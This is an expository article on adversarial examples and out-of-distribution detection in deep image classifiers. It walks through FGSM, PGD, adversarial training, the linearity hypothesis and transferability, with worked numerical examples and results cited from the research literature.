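# Adversarial examples and out-of-distribution detection in deep neural networks

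## Classifiers, adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs

Deep neural networks classify images very accurately when the images resemble their training data, but two kinds of input often cause errors. An adversarial example is an ordinary image that someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it, though a person would notice nothing wrong. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike anything in the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a selfie sent to an app that recognises dishes of food. In both cases the network often gives a wrong answer with high confidence, which is dangerous when the network helps drive a car.

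Researchers have mostly studied adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs separately, with separate benchmarks. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, survey the smaller body of work that studies them together. A deployed system can receive both kinds of input, and an attacker can combine them.

### What a classifier computes

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel if it is in colour), usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call the list $x$. Once training has fixed its weights, the network is simply a function that turns $x$ into $K$ numbers $z_1,\dots,z_K$, one for each class it knows. These class scores are the logits, and the network's answer is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

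$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

In a classifier with only two classes, cat and dog, logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Raising the cat logit to 4 increases the cat probability to 0.98. Because the probabilities are computed from exponentials of the logits, a modest change in the logits can change the probabilities a lot. The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the known classes, so even for a photograph of a fox, the classifier divides all the probability between cat and dog. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the most probable digit received an average probability of 91%.

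Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is near 0 when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them slightly to lower it. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels. The resulting input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

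Most of the experiments in this field use four public collections of images:

- MNIST: 70,000 handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 numbers per image.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, 32 by 32 pixels, so 3,072 numbers per image.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): over 600,000 digits from photographs of house numbers.
- ImageNet: more than 14 million photographs, of which most experiments use a contest version with a thousand classes.

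The size of an alteration $\delta$ is usually measured in one of two ways. The max norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file, gives a max norm of 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of 1.74. Shifting only one value by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms.

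### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

Suppose the network correctly puts $x$ in class $c$. In the definition that Croce and Hein (2020) use in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k z_k(x') \neq c, \qquad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

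where $d$ is the number of values in the image. In words: the answer changes, the alteration stays within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ in some stated norm, and the result is still a valid image. No human observer appears in the formula. The budget stands in for one, on the assumption that a change smaller than $\varepsilon$ cannot alter what the picture shows. With a big enough budget an attacker could simply paint a dog over the cat, and the network would be right to change its answer.

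Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples in deep networks and gave them that name. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for the change with the smallest Euclidean norm that would make a network assign an image to a chosen class, while keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. The search succeeded for every image and network they tried. In their best-known examples, AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network at the time, classified pictures of various subjects as ostriches after changes that are hard to see.

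Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes of the same size. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel. With random noise about sixteen times larger, accuracy was still 51%, even though a person could hardly read the digits. Adversarial examples also carry over between networks, so they don't just exploit an accident of one training run. The team split the MNIST training images into two halves, made adversarial examples for a network trained on one half, and enlarged the changes to about 0.1 per pixel. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, misclassified 98% of them, and one trained on the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of that size caused error rates below 3%.

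The idea also arose separately in computer security. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online later, studied how easily an attacker could evade a malware filter. They also followed a gradient, moving downhill on the score that separates malicious from legitimate inputs. They first altered a handwritten "3" until a support vector machine (an older, simpler kind of classifier) classified it as a "7". They then tested the attack on PDF files, where an attacker can easily add content but cannot safely remove it. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear filter. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their score was so flat that the attack had no gradient to follow. The attack succeeded against them once it also favored changes that made the file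 resemble legitimate ones.

Most later attacks either need less computation or search more thoroughly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the input gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller such steps and, after each one, moves the image back within the perturbation limit if it exceeds it.

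Even PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein write out the input gradient of the cross-entropy as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is almost 1, every other $p_i$ is almost 0, and the gradient rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic. The attack then stalls, and the network looks robust when it is merely hard to differentiate. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, dividing the logits by a constant was enough to let PGD make progress again, even though this changes none of the network's decisions. AutoAttack addresses the problem with a fixed set of four complementary attacks that have no settings to tune. In tests on more than 50 published models, it produced a lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 of the models, the drop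 was over ten percentage points. Claims of robustness, including those made for detectors, are therefore only about as reliable as the attacks used to test them.

The main defence is adversarial training: at each step, attack the network as it currently stands, then train it on the attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express this as one problem inside another,

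$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

with the attacker choosing $\delta$ to raise the loss and the trainer choosing the weights $\theta$ to lower it. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they ran. The figure has risen a good deal since. According to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public RobustBench leaderboard gets 75.28% right under AutoAttack with a max-norm budget of 8/255. It gets 93.6% right on untouched images, against 99.5% for the best undefended model. So about a quarter of the images still end up in a wrong class under attack, and the defence costs some six points of ordinary accuracy.

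### Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

Whether an input is OOD depends on the training data as well as on the input. An image of a house number from SVHN is OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but in-distribution for one trained on SVHN.

An OOD detector computes a detection score for each input and compares it with a threshold. By the convention in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), the detector accepts inputs that score above the threshold as normal and flags the rest. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline.

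Two measures of a detector's performance are common. The first is the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, where normal inputs count as the positives. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags when the threshold is set so that 95% of normal inputs pass. Many papers report its complement, FPR95, which is the share of OOD inputs that pass. The second measure, AUROC, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random normal input scores higher than a random abnormal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

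A small example shows how the true negative rate and the AUROC differ. Of twenty normal photographs, the cat-and-dog classifier's detector scores nine at 0.95, ten at 0.85 and one at 0.60. It scores four foxes at 0.50, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.80 lets through nineteen of the twenty normal photographs, or 95%, and flags three of the four foxes, so the true negative rate is 75%. The AUROC is the fraction of the 80 possible pairs of a normal photograph and a fox in which the normal photograph has the higher score. This is true of 20 + 19 + 19 + 9 = 67 pairs, so the AUROC is 67/80, or 0.84.

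AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so a score can be useful even when its values are absurd. The digit classifier gave noise images 91% confidence, but they still ranked below real digits often enough for an AUROC of 0.90. However, a detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested the softmax baseline on a CIFAR-10 network, with house numbers from SVHN as the out-of-distribution data. The AUROC was again 0.90, but the detector caught only 32% of the house numbers when its threshold was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

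Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs raises about fifty false alarms for each correct one, even if it catches every OOD input.

### Four pictures and two tasks

New data can differ from the training data through a semantic shift, which introduces new classes, or a covariate shift, which changes how the existing classes look. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift more precisely as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given an input stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. Its example of a semantic shift is a bicycle shown to a system that wasn't trained on bicycles, and its example of a covariate shift is familiar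 objects at night.

Karunanayake and colleagues arrange their survey on these two axes. On the covariate axis, adversarial examples are closest to the training data because the change is nearly invisible. Changes of style and domain, such as sketches in place of photographs, are further out. On the semantic axis, near-OOD inputs, whose classes resemble the known ones, are closer than far-OOD inputs. Adversarially perturbed OOD inputs differ from the training data on both axes. The survey's decision to classify adversarial examples as covariate shift does not establish whether they fall outside the training distribution.

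Four pictures, shown to the cat-and-dog classifier with a detector in front of it, illustrate the scheme's consequences: a clean cat, a slightly perturbed cat, a fox and a slightly perturbed fox. The survey separates two tasks that call for different responses.

| Picture | Unified robustness | Robust OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | Accept and answer "cat" | Accept |
| Perturbed cat | The perturbation targets the classifier: answer "cat" regardless, or flag the image | The perturbation targets the detector: accept regardless |
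| Clean fox | Flag | Flag |
| Perturbed fox | Not part of the task | The perturbation targets the detector: flag regardless |

Unified robustness means handling adversarial examples and clean OOD inputs with a single method. Some methods make the classifier itself resistant. Others are unified detectors, which for a cat-or-dog classifier would flag both a perturbed image of a cat and a clean image of a fox. Robust OOD detection is concerned only with whether the detector can still separate known from unknown inputs when an attacker has perturbed them to mislead it, not with whether the classifier can tell cats from dogs. In this setting, the attacker follows the gradient of the detection score instead of the gradient of the classifier's loss.

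Unified detection and robust OOD detection can conflict, as with the perturbed cat. A unified detector may reject the image, and this counts as a success. For a robust OOD detector, rejecting it is an error, because the image still shows a cat and should reach the classifier. A detector that reacts to any slight perturbation could therefore do well at unified detection and badly at robust OOD detection.

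Neither column covers an attacker who wants the perturbed cat image both to pass the detector and to be classified as "dog". That requires a detector-aware (or adaptive) attack, which targets the classifier and the detector at once. The survey's definition of unified robustness assumes that the perturbation targets only the classifier, so a method can fully meet the definition and still fail against an attacker who knows about the detector.

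## The argument that linearity causes adversarial examples

When adversarial examples were discovered, their cause was unknown. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the misclassified inputs form low-probability "pockets". A test set would almost never contain such an input, but one would lie close to nearly every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. Other early guesses included the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little regularisation, which means measures that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely.

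*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that networks are vulnerable because they respond to their inputs too linearly and because those inputs have so many dimensions. There was already some evidence for this in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier with no hidden layers, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixels. A typical change of 0.062 per pixel cut its accuracy to zero. Two networks with hidden layers needed changes of 0.058 and 0.065, so the linear classifier was about as easy to attack.

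### Many small changes add up

The argument starts from the limited precision of the input. An ordinary digital image stores each value in 8 bits and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. If no value changes by more than that, the camera or file format could not have recorded the difference, so a sensible classifier should give both inputs the same class, at least when the classes are well separated. The perturbation $\delta$ is therefore limited in the max norm to $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ below the precision of the data.

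Now take a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Altering the input by $\delta$ changes its response to

$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta$$

so the response shifts by $w\cdot\delta$. Each term $w_i\delta_i$ of this sum can be at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. The worst alteration is therefore $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. (The 2014 text drops the $\varepsilon$ here; *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restores it before objecting to the argument.) If the input has $n$ values and the average size of a weight is $m$, the shift is

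$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

As the number of input values $n$ grows, the max norm of the alteration stays at $\varepsilon$, but the shift grows in proportion to $n$, as long as $m$ doesn't shrink.

For example, an MNIST image has $n = 784$ values. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Each pixel can then change the response by only 0.005, but 784 such changes in the same direction change it by 3.92. Suppose also that the unit's response to the clean image is 2, which a logistic function converts to a probability of 0.88 for the correct class. The attack lowers the response to −1.92 and the probability to 0.13.

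Random changes of the same size have very little effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, each contribution is 0.005 or −0.005 and most of them cancel. The variances of independent contributions add up, so the total has variance $n(\varepsilon m)^2$ and a typical size of $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n} = 0.005 \times 28 = 0.14$. The probability in the example would typically move by a percentage point or two. An attacker who changes each pixel by the same amount but chooses every sign correctly gets a total of $\varepsilon mn$, which is $\sqrt n$ times as large. That factor is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10.

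Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, later proved a matching result in the Euclidean norm. To change a linear classifier's answer, noise in a random direction must be about $\sqrt n$ times as large as the smallest perturbation that changes it. The same holds for a non-linear classifier whose decision boundary curves little enough. This fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that a network still classified half of its digits correctly under noise sixteen times as large as a successful attack.

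The 2014 paper calls the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages inside pictures. A linear unit responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if something else in the image has a much greater amplitude. A perturbation that looks like faint background noise to a person can therefore affect the unit's output more than the digit in the image does.

So far the argument is simple algebra. It proves that a linear classifier can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, so extreme non-linearity isn't necessary for them. It doesn't yet cover deep networks.

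### Why deep networks might respond the same way

The argument relies on the hypothesis that people deliberately build networks to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit, passes a positive weighted sum through unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Both functions are made of straight pieces. The older sigmoid unit has an S-shaped response, but practitioners tune sigmoid networks carefully to keep the units mostly on the nearly straight middle of the curve, because the flat ends give training almost no gradient to follow.

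A network of ReLU or maxout units is exactly linear as long as no unit switches from one linear piece to another. Within such a region, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the effective weights are the gradient of that logit with respect to the input. The derivation for a single unit then applies unchanged. It still applies approximately if the perturbation crosses into neighbouring regions with similar slopes, but it fails if the slopes change a lot within a distance of $\varepsilon$.

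Whether they do is a fact about trained networks, and the design of the units can't settle it, since enough straight pieces can approximate any curve. The paper says as much when it offers the claim as a hypothesis to test. (*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later counted more switches along the attack direction than along random ones.)

### The fast gradient sign method

If the hypothesis is right, an attacker shouldn't need an expensive search like the one Szegedy and colleagues ran with L-BFGS. It should be enough to pretend that the loss is linear around the image and solve that easier problem. The linear approximation is

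$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L$$

The first term is fixed, and the second is the same kind of dot product as before, with the input gradient in place of the weights. So the best alteration within the budget is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient computation, about as much work as a single training step on that image. The sign function discards the sizes of the gradient's entries, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as the one that affects it most. This does not weaken the attack under a max-norm constraint, which limits each pixel's change separately.

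The paper's best-known picture shows the method applied to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Goodfellow reports in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the network classified a photograph as a panda with 60% confidence before the perturbation and as a gibbon with 99% confidence after it. The $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image once GoogLeNet has converted it to real numbers. The perturbation exists only in the 32-bit values that go into the network, so the example meets the precision premise literally, but saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would remove the attack.

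### Logistic regression, where the method is exact

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is no longer an approximation. Write the label $y$ as +1 or −1. The model gives class +1 the probability $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its loss on an example is

$$\zeta\big(-y(w\cdot x+b)\big), \qquad \zeta(z) = \log(1+e^{z})$$

The input gradient of this loss is $-yw$ times a positive number, so the FGSM step is $-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Since $w\cdot\mathrm{sign}(w)$ is the sum of the absolute weights, or the L1 norm $\|w\|_1$, the loss on the attacked example is

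$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)\big)$$

No other change within the budget can raise the loss more, because the response is linear and $\zeta$ is an increasing function. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) pointed out that the formula printed in 2014 mishandles the label, so that for one of the two classes the "attack" lowers the loss.

Training on this loss resembles L1 weight decay, an older technique that keeps the weights small by adding a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the training loss. Here the penalty is added inside $\zeta$ instead. With the numbers used earlier, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is 3.92. For an example that the model classifies correctly with a response of 10, the attacked loss is $\zeta(-6.08)$, or about 0.002, so the penalty has almost disappeared. Weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1 would still add the full 3.92. The 2014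 paper concludes that weight decay is more pessimistic because it keeps penalising a model that already has a safe margin. Galloway and colleagues object that the penalty fades only for small $\varepsilon$. In their runs with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, most of the training took place where $\zeta$ is nearly a straight line, so the two penalties were effectively the same.

To test the attack, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean test images and 99% on the same images perturbed by FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. FGSM adds the same perturbation, the sign pattern of the weights, to every 3 and its negative to every 7. To a person, the pattern looks unrelated to 3s or 7s.

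This is the argument's cleanest demonstration, because the model has no non-linearity that could explain the errors. But some linear classifiers are less fragile. Galloway and colleagues trained the same kind of model with strong weight decay, starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The same attack then caused 59% errors, though the model also misclassified 4% of clean images. They also explain that the original perturbation looks meaningless because taking the sign of each weight turns the near-zero weights around the image border into full-strength noise. So a linear model's vulnerability depends a good deal on which weights training has found, as well as on the number of dimensions.

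### One-step attacks on deeper networks

The main experiments apply FGSM to networks with hidden layers. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked test images with an average confidence of 79.3%, and a maxout network misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a convolutional maxout network (one that applies the same small filters across the image) misclassified 87.15% and gave the incorrect classes an average probability of 96.6%.

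An $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 is about 64 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so the precision premise can't justify it. The paper instead justifies it on the grounds that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 isn't directly comparable to the 8/255 of later work, because preprocessing had left the images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, making 0.1 about a fifth of a standard deviation.

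Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, later wrote that the budget $\varepsilon$ should be as large as possible while the correct label is sure to stay the same, and that the purpose was never to make the change invisible. He favours the max norm because it does this better than the alternatives. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a handwritten 4 by a Euclidean distance of 4.8 and leaves it a 4, while one 4 and one 9 in the dataset are only 2.83 apart. In the max norm, the same noise has size 0.3, and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s.

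The 2013 experiments suggest that the direction of the change causes the errors, and not merely the degrading of the image by a change this large. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused at most 5% errors in the two sigmoid networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested on MNIST. The 89.4% error rate came from a different network, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter.

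The success of FGSM is what the hypothesis predicted, and it is good evidence that the gradient at the clean image points towards errors. It is weaker evidence that the network is linear all the way from the clean image to the perturbed one. The attack succeeds if the loss at the perturbed image is high enough to change the network's answer, even if the loss curves a lot in between and a better perturbation exists in another direction. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to arrive at similar images when the budget is small, but not when it is larger. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats the advantage of many-step attacks as evidence against the linear hypothesis. Other work still infers linearity from FGSM's success. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the accuracy a network loses under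 FGSM to measure how linear it is. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that a single gradient step is enough for most convolutional networks, where "most" refers to a random choice of weights.

The team examined linearity more directly by varying $\varepsilon$. They moved one test image, a 4, forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and recorded the maxout network's ten logits. Plotted against $\varepsilon$, the logits followed visibly straight segments. The network classified the image as a 4 only in a narrow range around the original, and outside that range the wrong classifications stayed the same over long stretches. Goodfellow shows the same kind of plot for a photograph of a car, with the perturbation scaled from −10 to 10 times its usual size.

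If adversarial examples sat in tiny pockets, the answer should flicker between right and wrong along such a line, and it doesn't. That counts heavily against the pocket picture, at least in the direction the attack uses. But each plot covers one image and one line through a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The straightness is also clearest far from the data, where the network is extrapolating, whereas the attack depends on what happens in the first short stretch next to the image. (The paper's appendix uses the same far-off straightness to explain why networks are confident about random noise.)

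### Training on FGSM images

A cheap attack makes adversarial training cheap too. The 2014 version mixes clean and attacked images in equal parts:

$$\tilde L = \tfrac12\, L(x, y) + \tfrac12\, L\big(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),\, y\big)$$

The linear account doesn't imply that adversarial training must fail. A purely linear classifier cannot stay constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs, but a network with a hidden layer can if it has enough units. This follows from the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that such networks can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right function.

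At the time, adversarial training was meant to reduce error on clean images as much as to improve robustness. It lowered a maxout network's MNIST test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. The team then enlarged the layers from 240 units to 1,600 and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Test error averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for the enlarged network without adversarial training. On FGSM images with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network's confidence was still high when it misclassified these images, averaging 81.4%.

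The fall from 89.4% to 17.9% may not all reflect real robustness, because a network can reduce its loss on FGSM images in two ways. It can become resistant to every change within the budget, or its loss surface can become curved near the training images, so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction while perturbations in other directions still do damage. The second is a form of gradient masking, and an evaluation that uses only FGSM can't distinguish it from the first.

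The 2014 paper's results hint at gradient masking. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 19.6% on attack images made for the original network, slightly higher than the 17.9% on images made for the trained network itself. Attacks that use a network's own gradient should cause more errors than attacks that use a different network's gradient.

Tramèr, Goodfellow and colleagues repeated the experiment on several MNIST networks with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. In the network closest in design to the 2014 maxout network, which had four fully connected hidden layers, FGSM training reduced the error under FGSM from 92.4% to 25.5%. The error was 47.5% when the attacker took a small random step before following the gradient, to get away from the curved loss surface near the image. The undefended network had an error of 95.4% under that attack, so part of the improvement was real. One of the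 convolutional networks had an error of only 3.7% under FGSM after training, but 29.3% on adversarial images made for another network. The undefended version had an error of 55.8% on those same images, so the trained network's resistance was also partly real, though much weaker than the FGSM figure suggests.

FGSM training can also look better than it is in other ways. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found ImageNet models that did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack used the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the models had learned to infer the label from the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues found that, for large $\varepsilon$, FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD.

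This failure can happen within one epoch (one pass through the training data). *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack dropped from 45% to 0.5% in that time, while the network remained robust to FGSM. Starting each FGSM step from a random point can prevent the collapse, according to the review of earlier work in *SORA* (2026).

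These findings complicate the linear explanation more than they refute it. Networks with ordinary training were linear enough for a single gradient step to fool them. But when networks built from the same piecewise linear units were trained against that attack, they became strongly curved around the data. The units alone therefore don't guarantee near-linearity, and ordinary training must produce it.

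### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

The most puzzling property of adversarial examples was that they transfer between models, and the 2014 paper claims to give the first explanation of this. If each network made errors in its own irregular regions of input space, there would be no reason for two networks to misclassify the same image, let alone give it the same wrong label.

The explanation has two parts. The first is that an attack needs only a roughly correct direction. In the worked example, the full shift of 3.92 requires the right sign for all 784 pixels. An attacker who gets three quarters of the signs right still produces a shift of 1.96, which is half the full shift and fourteen times what random noise typically produces. Doubling $\varepsilon$ brings the shift back to 3.92. A perturbation made for one network should therefore work on any other whose effective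 weights point in a broadly similar direction.

In the second part of the argument, the paper proposes that the weights are similar because networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. That classifier's weights come out much the same whichever sample of the data it is trained on, because learning methods that generalise must find roughly the same thing. Goodfellow illustrates this with two logistic regressions, trained on different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s, whose weights look alike.

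The 2013 tables give this argument some support, but it is uneven. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for a linear classifier with moderate weight decay, typically changing each pixel by 0.1, and tested them on two sigmoid networks, which misclassified 35.9% and 27.3% of them. Random noise of the same size caused no errors. But when the examples were made for a linear classifier with very little weight decay, which needed a smaller change of 0.062, the same two networks misclassified only 2% and 3.9%.

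The 2014 test compares the wrong classes that different models choose. The team made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network, kept the ones that fooled it, and gave them to two shallow models. Softmax regression is linear, while the radial basis function (RBF) network is very non-linear because it scores an image by its distance from a stored centre. If the maxout network's errors come from its resemblance to a linear classifier, softmax regression should choose the same wrong class as the maxout network more often than the RBF network does.

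| | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the maxout network's wrong class, out of all images that fooled the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Gave the same wrong class, counting only images that both models got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first row by the second shows that about 65% of the images fooled softmax regression and 29% fooled the RBF network. So the linear model was both more likely to be fooled and more likely to be fooled in the same way, as the hypothesis predicts.

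The RBF network's 54.3% agreement is a difficulty for the argument because it is far above the 11% or so expected if two unrelated models picked evenly among the nine wrong digits. The RBF network also gave softmax regression's wrong class 53.6% of the time, and the paper infers that the RBF network has a strong linear component. A simpler possible explanation is that some digits look alike, so any model that misclassifies a 4 is likely to call it a 9. The paper doesn't report how often these models agree on their ordinary mistakes, which would have been a useful control. The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% is better evidence than either number alone. The paper says only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of the shared errors.

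The test also used only MNIST, where transfer seems to be unusually easy. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) found relatively little transfer between ImageNet networks when the perturbations were as small as possible. With a thousand classes, networks agree on the same wrong class even less often. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) reports, in its review of earlier results, that transfer to a class the attacker chooses is far less successful than transfer to any wrong class.

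Attackers can improve their chances of fooling an unfamiliar network by making images that fool several others at once. Goodfellow reproduces a table from Liu and colleagues, who made images to fool four ImageNet networks and tested them on a fifth. The fifth network's accuracy was between 0% and 6%, depending on which network they had held out. This would be expected if networks share a direction of weakness, since averaging over four of them should cancel their individual differences. However, the changes were fairly large, at about 17 steps out of 255 for a typical pixel value. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that when changes of up to around 16/255 are allowed, high transfer to any wrong class may just mean that the perturbation has degraded the image for every network.

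Experiments in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance avoid this problem, because a spoiled image wouldn't consistently end up in the chosen class. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) optimised a single perturbation to push twenty images of one class into another. Perturbations of the raw pixels worked on new networks about as often as on the networks used to make them, or slightly less often. Perturbations of the networks' internal layers transferred much worse. Both results fit the 2014 account fairly well, since under that account one direction should work for many images, and the similarity between networks is in how they respond to pixels. However, the results would also fit any other account in which networks learn the same pixel patterns from the data.

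### Tests of rival hypotheses

The remaining experiments check whether some simpler remedy removes adversarial examples. All of them use MNIST and FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

| Model | Error on attacked images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, ordinary training | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network, trained with every pixel shifted randomly by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ | 86.2% | 97.3% |
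| Maxout network, trained with uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged, attack aimed at all | 91.1% | not given |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged, attack aimed at one | 87.9% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Training with random noise made hardly any difference. Under the linear argument, this is because the expected dot product of zero-mean noise with any weight vector is zero, so a noisy image is usually no harder for the network to classify than a clean one, and is often slightly easier. A network could be trained on such images for a very long time without the training data including anything like an FGSM perturbation. But this result does not distinguish the linear explanation from the one based on rare pockets, because random noise would almost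 never hit those pockets either.

The ensemble experiment tested whether each network has its own flaws that would cancel out when the networks were averaged. The twelve networks differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights, the order of the data and the units that dropout (a regularisation method that switches off units at random) removed during training. Images made to fool one member still fooled the average of all twelve 87.9% of the time. The networks therefore share the weakness, which is hard to reconcile with any theory based on accidents of training. An ensemble of different kinds of model might have done better, but the experiment did not test this.

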